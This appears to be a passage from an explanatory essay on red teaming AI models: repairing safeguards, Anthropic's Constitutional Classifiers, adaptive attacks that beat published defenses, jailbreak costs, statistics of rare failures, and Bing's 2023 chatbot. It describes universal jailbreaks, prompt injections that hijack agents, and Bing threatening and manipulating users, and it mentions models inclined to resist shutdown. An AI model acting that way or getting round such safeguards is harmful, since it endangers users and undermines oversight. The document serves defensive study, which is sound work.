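In one of Anthropic's examples, someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have counted as severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it also makes a jailbreak of one company's model look less serious if a competitor has already released a similar model with weak safeguards.

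### Four kinds of repair

Once a developer decides that a finding matters, it can train the model further, add or change a filter, limit what the product can do, or turn the failure into a new evaluation. Most serious findings call for more than one of these.

To fix a model through further training, the developer collects the cases in which it failed, pairs them with better answers, and trains it to prefer those answers. The fix is then part of the model itself. This matters most for open-weight models, because people who download and run them can switch off a separate filter. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals from such models, and the developer can't patch a copy that someone else is running. Because the model learns from examples, nobody can be sure how far the fix extends beyond cases like those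 in the training set.

A filter on requests or answers is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, so the developer can replace it without retraining the main model. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 this way in less than three weeks. Deciding what the filter should block is hard, because a request to find security flaws in a piece of software may come from its owner or from a thief. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A wider margin stops more attacks but also obstructs more legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut the number of biology questions that the system handed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Before the update, many of the questions it handed over were ordinary ones about lab results or symptoms.

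Product limits restrict what the model can do or who can use it. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, asks the user to confirm before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and people can run it without logging in to their accounts. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reserves some of the riskier capabilities of GPT-5.5 for users who have verified their identity. These limits don't remove the flaw, but they reduce the damage if someone exploits it. They also make the product less convenient, and a confirmation step only helps if the user reads the request before clicking.

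Developers can turn a successful attack into an evaluation and use it to check whether a later change has undone the fix. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI reran jailbreak strategies from earlier in its external red-teaming campaigns and reported that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. Developers can also build such evaluations from incidents in real use. An evaluation doesn't fix anything by itself, and passing it shows only that the old attacks no longer work.

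Sometimes even this check doesn't happen. The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most or all of the harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute to retest had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, but the public has only the company's own tests as evidence that it fixed one of the most serious problems outsiders had found.

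### Repair in rounds

One fix is rarely enough, so developers repeat the process and try to measure whether it is working. In its 2023 paper on the Llama 2 models, Meta tracked the average number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a response violating its rules. For the smallest chat model, this number fell from 1.8 (about one every 33 minutes) to 0.45 (less than one every two hours) over several rounds of red teaming and further training. Meta also reran the successful prompts from earlier rounds on each new version, which rejected 90 percent of them on average.

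The hourly count is the more informative of the two because the testers could try something new. But it measures the testers as well as the model, so it would also fall if they got tired or ran out of ideas, and rise if the company hired better testers.

Microsoft used what it called a "break-fix" cycle on its small Phi-3 models. In each round, according to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), the team prepared training data, trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and ran standard safety benchmarks. Red teamers then tested the model, and their findings determined the data for the next round. The team concluded that the cycle had significantly reduced harmful content in a range of scenarios, but warned that the models kept the same basic limitations as any other language model and that people building on them might need further safeguards.

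The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) adds that Microsoft reused the smallest model's datasets, slightly enlarged, on the larger models in the family. This saved work because one model's failures could help fix several others. It's less clear how well the data covered failures that only the larger models would have. The red team whose findings guided the training also supplied the before-and-after comparison for the smallest model, so the result is weaker evidence about problems that team didn't look for.

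By December 2025, OpenAI was running a loop in which software did much of the searching for attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that looks for prompt injections that work against the browser agent. The attacker can first test an idea in a simulator, which returns what the agent would have done, along with reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. Like DeepMind's 2022 attacker, it is trained with rewards for success. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

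OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, focusing on the attacks that currently work. It uses records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions, and it can add techniques seen in real attacks to the same process. A new class of attack found this way led OpenAI to send an update to all Atlas users that month. The company has continued to build automated attackers, including GPT-Red in 2026.

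This design improves on a fixed list of failures because the attacker can change its approach after each repair. OpenAI also said its attacker had found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. But it did not publish success rates from before and after the December update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. The company thinks prompt injection, like online fraud, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

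### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented example of repeated repair is a filter Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many correct answers, and an amateur couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

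The filter starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the rules allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes large numbers of requests and answers that illustrate the rules. Software then translates and rephrases these examples and applies known jailbreaks to them. If a new danger emerges, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

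Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, a word or piece of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if

*p*(harmful | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ) > *τ*

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens written so far and *τ* is a threshold that Anthropic chooses. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers, and stops them earlier, but it also stops more harmless ones.

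To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Participants extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best result was six out of ten.

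One submission at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because the error was in the system around the classifier, a test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be used in a commercial product. Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on automated jailbreak attempts that it had kept out of the training data. With this filter, the model refused more than 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent without it. The filter raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7 percent. The thousands of hours of human attacks therefore tested the strict prototype, while Sharma and colleagues' evidence for the practical version comes mostly from automated tests.

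In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions, one per level. Four participants passed all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Hundreds of invited attackers had found none in an earlier paid campaign. That campaign used different questions, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the public challenge showed that the earlier result had not ruled out a universal jailbreak of this kind of system.

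Anthropic kept attacking its own filter, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two classes of attack that got past the original design. They worked partly because one of its two classifiers judged answers without seeing the requests. The researchers replaced both with a single "exchange classifier" that judges each answer together with its request. This took about 50 percent more compute, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total.

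Human red teamers tried to make each version answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
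| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None with detail close to an unguarded model's |

The success rate halved between the first version and the second, but with only two successes against the second, the difference could easily be due to chance. The versions also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. In a footnote, the researchers report a large exception to the result for the two-stage version. Experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. So whether testers find such a jailbreak depends a great deal on who they are and what tools they have.

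The final version adds a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced that activity. This version flags 0.05 percent of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, and uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no red teamer found a jailbreak that consistently got highly detailed answers to all the questions. The clearest gain over the whole series is in cost. Anthropic can now run a filter of at least comparable strength for much less money and with far fewer unnecessary refusals, which makes companies more likely to use one.

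### Whether the fixes hold

Attackers can adapt to a fix. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of what happens when they do. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defenses that other researchers and companies had published. Some changed the model's instructions, some trained the model on known attacks, some used filters, and some relied on a hidden check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, usually in tests that used fixed lists of old attacks or automated methods not adapted to the defense.

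Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, gave them plenty of computing power, and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. Against two defenses based on instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1 percent on a fixed test to more than 95 percent. Against a model trained to resist hijacking, it rose from 2 to 96 percent. Three of the four filters failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

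A developer that fixes its model against a set list of attacks and then tests it on a similar list will therefore overestimate the model's safety against attackers who adapt to the fix. The model may have learned to recognize the examples while keeping the weakness that made them work. Attackers also have the advantage of going second, since they can study a defense for as long as it stays in place. The 99 percent block rate for Fable 5 and OpenAI's blocking of every verified jailbreak from its campaigns are therefore evidence that particular vulnerabilities have been fixed, but only weak evidence about the next attack.

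Nasr and colleagues' results don't necessarily apply to every safeguard. The researchers wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, so they deliberately didn't measure how hard it was. Their automated attacks on the filters could use the filters' confidence scores, which a company can hide from the public. Most of the filters were small models, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve defenses they tested. The researchers still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though stacking several of them didn't solve the problem.

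Their discussion of training also partly supports OpenAI's loop. In earlier work on image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed quickly once attackers adapted. Adversarial training produced meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks as it went on, and even then only against the types of attack it had used. OpenAI's automated attacker follows this more successful approach, but the agent could still be vulnerable to attacks unlike any the attacker has learned to make.

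### Raising the price of an attack

Developers can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. If bypassing it takes an expert a day, it will stop most attackers, and the rest may be noticed while they try. Anthropic makes roughly this argument for Fable 5. It says that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them require substantial time or resources and to find the serious ones before criminals do.

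The UK AI Security Institute's figures support the claim that jailbreaking has become harder, although the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier model and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. In the 2026 test of GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse, a figure that The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives. The two tests covered different subjects and models, so the shorter time isn't evidence that jailbreaking has become easier since the earlier test.

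Jailbreaking can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested a model on difficult science questions using two of the attacks that had worked against their first filter. Its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and to 32 percent with the other. An amateur relying on such answers would be misled more often. The researchers were only partly reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that attackers could probably find methods that reduced accuracy less.

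The effort needed to break a model also varies widely with the kind of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the UK institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have invested in protecting a few subjects, and those fixes don't automatically protect the others. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack, which is some evidence against the hope that smarter models will be safer without extra work. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

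The gap between companies is just as wide. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5 the cost was $58 across all the domains tested, and $24 for cyber misuse alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

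Even $14,000 would not deter a government or a well-funded criminal group. The price also tends to fall sharply once somebody publishes a working attack. The UK institute's ten-minute jailbreak was quick because the expert could reuse a publicly known vulnerability, while the seven-hour one required developing a new attack. So the price stays high only if the developer learns of new jailbreaks and fixes them quickly. An attacker who finds one model too expensive to break can also try another that costs less to break, if it is capable enough for the job.

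The institute itself argues that strong safeguards buy time. As it gets cheaper to build a model with a given dangerous ability, more developers will be able to make one, and some will protect it badly or not at all. Good defenses on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which that ability becomes cheap and easy to get. The institute notes that others call this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. I think this delay is the most convincing reason to keep repairing safeguards, but its value depends on how people use it.

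## What a clean result proves about rare failures

After a repair, testers may attack a model thousands of times without breaking it. How much this proves depends on the number of attacks and how closely they resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with the same probability *p* every time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others, like separate rolls of a die. A single try misses the failure with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* tries all miss it is

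P(no failures in *n* tries) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 tries without a failure, and a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000. The chance of a clean result drops to 5 percent only at about 3,000 tries.

Testers have the opposite problem, because they know the result and want the failure rate. They can ask how high *p* could be before a clean result would be surprising, and statisticians usually draw that line at 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

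*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* tries would happen less than 5 percent of the time. This upper limit is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular disaster.

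If an AI model is tested 10,000 times without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that could mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, which equals three full days of traffic. The same ratio applies to any period, so showing that a failure happens less than once a year takes three years' worth of use without one.

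Some statisticians find the rule too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that it becomes even more pessimistic when people add several limits together. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 clean tries on each of 20 kinds of harm. The limits add up to 60 failures in 10,000 uses, but the 20 true rates are very unlikely to all be as high as their limits allow.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". The analyst should begin with what people already know about the likely failure rate and then adjust it in light of the clean tries. But the estimate depends on the starting point. If the analyst treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 10,000 clean tries is about 1 failure in 10,000 uses. Another standard "neutral" starting point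 halves that estimate, a difference of 5,000 failures a day at 100 million daily uses. The developer of a model with new abilities has less evidence for choosing a starting point than a surgeon with records of similar operations, so the plain upper limit is a reasonable default.

### Why red-team tries are not a random sample

The rule of three assumes that the tries are a random sample of real uses. Red teamers choose tries that are likely to make the model fail, so they find rare problems much faster. If ordinary users met a failure once in ten million conversations, a tester would need about 30 million random conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A skilled attacker with a good guess about the weak spot might need a few dozen.

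The disadvantage is that the attacker's hit rate is a poor guide to how often users will meet the failure. In the prompt-injection contest where one submission in eight succeeded, every submission was an attack, whereas most web pages contain none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a browser test in 110 environments, which Anthropic chose so that the model would always encounter the attack. Without safeguards, 2.64 percent of the attempts succeeded. To estimate the rate in ordinary browsing, the red team would have to multiply this figure by the share of pages that carry such an attack, which it cannot measure. If the share were one in 100,000, about one page in four million would hijack the agent.

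The hit rate also depends on the attacker. Anthropic reports results for two versions of Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Without the extra filters that look for injected instructions, the success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from 9 percent with the first version to 57 percent with the second. Against Claude Opus 5, it rose from 3 percent to 91 percent. The models were the same in both tests, but Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 only in the first.

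A clean result depends on the attacker in the same way. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He thought recent training had made such attacks much harder, but warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. By the rule of three, 6,000 failed attempts put the success rate below 1 in 2,000, but only for attempts like those already made.

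The number of attempts can overstate how much a test shows when the attempts are not independent. With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 withstood every attack in the browser test, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.27 percent. But ten attempts on the same scenario may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to only 110 attempts, and the limit would be 2.7 percent. Similarly, the attacks from crowdworkers who kept reusing one template for Anthropic in 2022 provided less information than the same number of independent attacks would have.

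Safeguards can also filter which attacks reach the model being tested. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and none of those attacks succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate near 0.1 percent. However, a cyber misuse classifier had already diverted about 64 percent of the requests to an older model. The requests that reached Fable 5.1 were the ones the classifier scored as less suspicious, so they may have been weaker attacks.

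*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that a deliberate search for failures can produce. The search can find a behavior so rare that no user would ever encounter it. It can also miss a common one, because the searchers attacked the wrong part of the system or settled on a lesser weakness. So even after a successful red-team campaign, a developer needs another way to estimate how often failures will occur.

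### When the attacker keeps trying

Someone who fails to break a model can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 9.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 63 percent chance in 100. A model that blocks 99 percent of attacks is therefore poor protection against an attacker who is willing to spend an afternoon making repeated attempts.

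Several of Anthropic's system cards give success rates for different numbers of attempts, so the formula can be compared with real tests. The figures for strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from the Fable 5.1 card. All but the Opus 4.5 figures are for models without additional safeguards against prompt injection.

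| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 9% | 6.5% |
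| Fable 5.1, coding, first version of Shade | 9.3% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78% (31 of 40 scenarios) |

The formula is fairly accurate for a few attempts but predicts too many successes for a large number, probably because some targets are much harder than others. The Opus 4.5 figures closely match a simple case in which attempts succeed 7.5 percent of the time on 63 percent of the targets and never on the rest. The chance of at least one success on a random target is then 4.7 percent after one attempt, 34 percent after ten, and 63 percent after 100. Three figures aren't enough to prove this explanation, and real targets probably vary more gradually. But an average success rate can clearly hide a group of tasks on which a persistent attacker is almost sure to succeed. Results can be very uneven, and in VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, no attack in a constrained coding environment succeeded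 in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

Real attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. They learn from their failures, so the fiftieth attempt may have a better chance than the first. But Anthropic notes that attackers outside the lab usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

With prompt injection, an attacker can also try many victims at once by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes read by AI agents. These attempts aren't independent either, because an email that hijacks one agent will probably hijack many others that run the same model. The average number of victims per email might look tolerable even though most emails hijack no agents and a few hijack several hundred.

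Most developers don't publish enough data for these comparisons. A VentureBeat comparison of several models' documents found that Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection evaluation for Gemini 3. On the current version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic now reports results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts, which for Fable 5.1 were 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0 percent. These rates are very low, but they don't show what would happen after 100 attempts, where the formula is least reliable.

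### Forecasting from the worst queries

The rule of three only uses whether each try failed. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to get more information from a test in which nothing went wrong. A model's answers vary, so a question it refused in testing might get a harmful answer once in several thousand repetitions. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. Two refused questions may have very different elicitation probabilities, and in a large deployment most of the danger often comes from the few questions with the highest.

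Their method starts with a sample of, for example, 1,000 queries of the kind the model will receive. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability *p*. They can do this by asking the model the same thing many times and counting the harmful answers. A cheaper way is to pick one specific harmful answer and have the model compute how likely it would be to give it. They then convert each probability into a score,

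ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises as *p* rises, and keep only the ten highest scores. For each of the ten, they note what fraction of the test queries scored at least that high. The top score belongs to 1 query in 1,000, the next to 2 in 1,000, and so on. They fit a straight line through these ten points:

ln(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The most dangerous of *n* deployment queries should be roughly a one-in-*n* query. The method therefore sets the fraction to 1/*n*, finds the corresponding score on the line, and converts that score back into a probability.

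The result can be alarming, as an invented example shows. Suppose a query at the top 1-in-100 level has an elicitation probability *p* of 0.03 percent, which makes −ln *p* about 8, and a query at the 1-in-1,000 level has a *p* of 1.8 percent, which makes −ln *p* about 4. If the scores follow a straight line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, and here it halves. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a −ln *p* of about 2, or a 14 percent chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 100,000 should have a 37 percent chance. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would very probably produce no harmful answers, but a deployment of 100,000 queries would almost certainly produce at least one.

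The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century, shows that the largest values from many distributions tend toward one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed one of them, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They then checked whether the forecasts worked.

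The main test used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. It then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

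Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are dangerous because a developer may then release a model it would otherwise have held back.

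Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, meaning the chance that at least one of *n* queries draws the harmful answer when the model answers each once. This is the persistent attacker's formula with a different probability for every attempt:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The risk of getting at least one harmful output across many queries can be high even when no single query has a high probability of eliciting one. An attacker may therefore succeed by trying many weak jailbreaks, without ever finding a strong one.

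In a smaller and more realistic test, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each query at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a key piece of useful information. In some cases, no query in the test set got such an answer even half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted 75 percent of these cases, so a developer relying on them would have missed a quarter.

The method also worked for failures that occur when nobody is attacking the model. Developers often give a model standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and some instructions may make it more inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 such instructions and had the model answer multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 when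 no instruction in the test sample had raised that probability above 50 percent. They caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a more open situation.

The forecasts can also help red teams decide how to spend their budget. A team might use an expensive model to write a few good attacks or a cheap one to write many more. In 223 such comparisons, the forecasts correctly identified the better option 63 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 54 percent from always making the more common choice. They were right 79 percent of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

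The largest gap between test and deployment in these experiments was about a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. The researchers expect the line to continue at that scale, but they haven't shown this. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it, and a small sample may not reach the part of the range where the line holds.

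A more serious limitation is that the experiments changed the number of queries but not their kind. Real attackers adjust to the model's answers, and users find new uses for the model. Developers can reduce the mismatch by building the sample from earlier traffic or a beta test, or by replaying real conversations, but none of these includes an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers continue measuring after release, tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic to estimate how much longer they can safely run the model.

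### An older result from software engineering

Engineers who build software for aircraft and other critical systems faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli at NASA, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability such systems need. It considered failure rates between one in ten million hours and one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. The same arithmetic limits what test mileage can show about self-driving cars and what a drug trial can show about rare side effects.

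Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Engineers might sometimes build software that was reliable enough, but demonstrating its reliability would be even harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that the paper grew out of requirements for failure rates below one per billion hours in some safety-critical systems. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

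Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. Engineers can plot how failures become rarer as they fix bugs, then extend the curve to predict later failure rates. Meta's falling count of rule violations per tester-hour is one such curve. But Butler and Finelli found that this method still needs too much testing to establish very low rates. Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that when one version fails, another may still work. This works as well as hoped only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do at such low failure rates takes the same impractical amount of testing.

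Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while noting that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

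The same arithmetic applies to language models, but developers don't need such extreme reliability for many AI failures. A developer might accept one rude answer in 100,000, and software can fairly quickly run the 300,000 clean tries needed to support a claim that the rate is no higher. Elicitation probabilities also give testers of language models some warning before a failure occurs, which testers of Butler and Finelli's aircraft software did not have.

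For the most severe harms, the problem is at least as bad as it was in 1993. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a developer might want less than one a year. At 100 million uses a day, that requires a failure rate below one in 36 billion, and demonstrating it would take about 110 billion tries without a failure. The tries would have to resemble real use, including attacks that people invent after release. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so the developer can't simply carry over the clean tries from the old one.

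Developers often respond by stacking several safeguards. If two filters each miss one attack in 1,000, together they would miss only one in a million, provided that their failures are independent. Anthropic makes a version of this argument for its agents, where an attack would have to get past one filter on incoming data and another on the agents' actions.

However, an attack unusual enough to get past one filter may also be more likely to get past the other. Safeguards can also work against each other. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model that the cyber classifier had diverted the request to. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Until testers measure how often the layers fail together, multiplying their separate failure rates will make the system look safer than the evidence supports.

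## How test conditions differ from real use

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Microsoft (2023) said it wanted real-world feedback as it expanded the preview to millions of people.

In a New York Times column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described a two-hour chat in which Bing wrote about wanting to hack computers, declared that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had pushed the chatbot by asking about its "shadow self", but it kept returning to love after he tried to change the subject. It also argued with other early users or threatened them.

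*The new Bing* (2023) explains that Microsoft and OpenAI began red teaming GPT-4 without safeguards in late summer 2022 to find out what harm it could do. Before the preview of Bing, a team from several disciplines ran many rounds of attacks on it, and other testers looked for faults without attacking it. To measure problems on a larger scale, Microsoft used a program that simulated a user. The program followed templates that experts had written for conversations likely to turn harmful, so it could only explore the kinds of conversation the experts had thought of.

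Bing's problems arose mainly in long chats. After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or use a tone the company had not intended. People were chatting with it for entertainment, a use Microsoft admitted it "didn't fully envision". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behavior would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

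A smaller trial had already exposed some of the behavior. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) found similar complaints on Microsoft's forum from as early as November 2022, about an earlier version code-named Sydney that had reportedly told one user "I am perfect and superior". A paid tester could also have talked to Bing for two hours if anyone had seen a reason to ask for it.

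On February 17, 2023, Microsoft capped Bing chats at five questions per session and 50 per day (Reuters, *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*). The Bing team said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages (Warren, *Microsoft limits Bing chat to five replies*). But 1 percent is a lot of chats for a product with millions of users. The cap kept people away from the conditions in which the model failed but did not change the model. Five days later, Search Engine Land reported that Microsoft was already relaxing the cap.

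### Three gaps

Bing's long chats are an example of the first gap between testing and use, situations nobody thought to test. Companies can narrow this gap by testing for longer, but competition gives them a reason to stop early. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said in a story carried by LAist that a company trying to anticipate every type of interaction might take so long that its competitors would undercut it.

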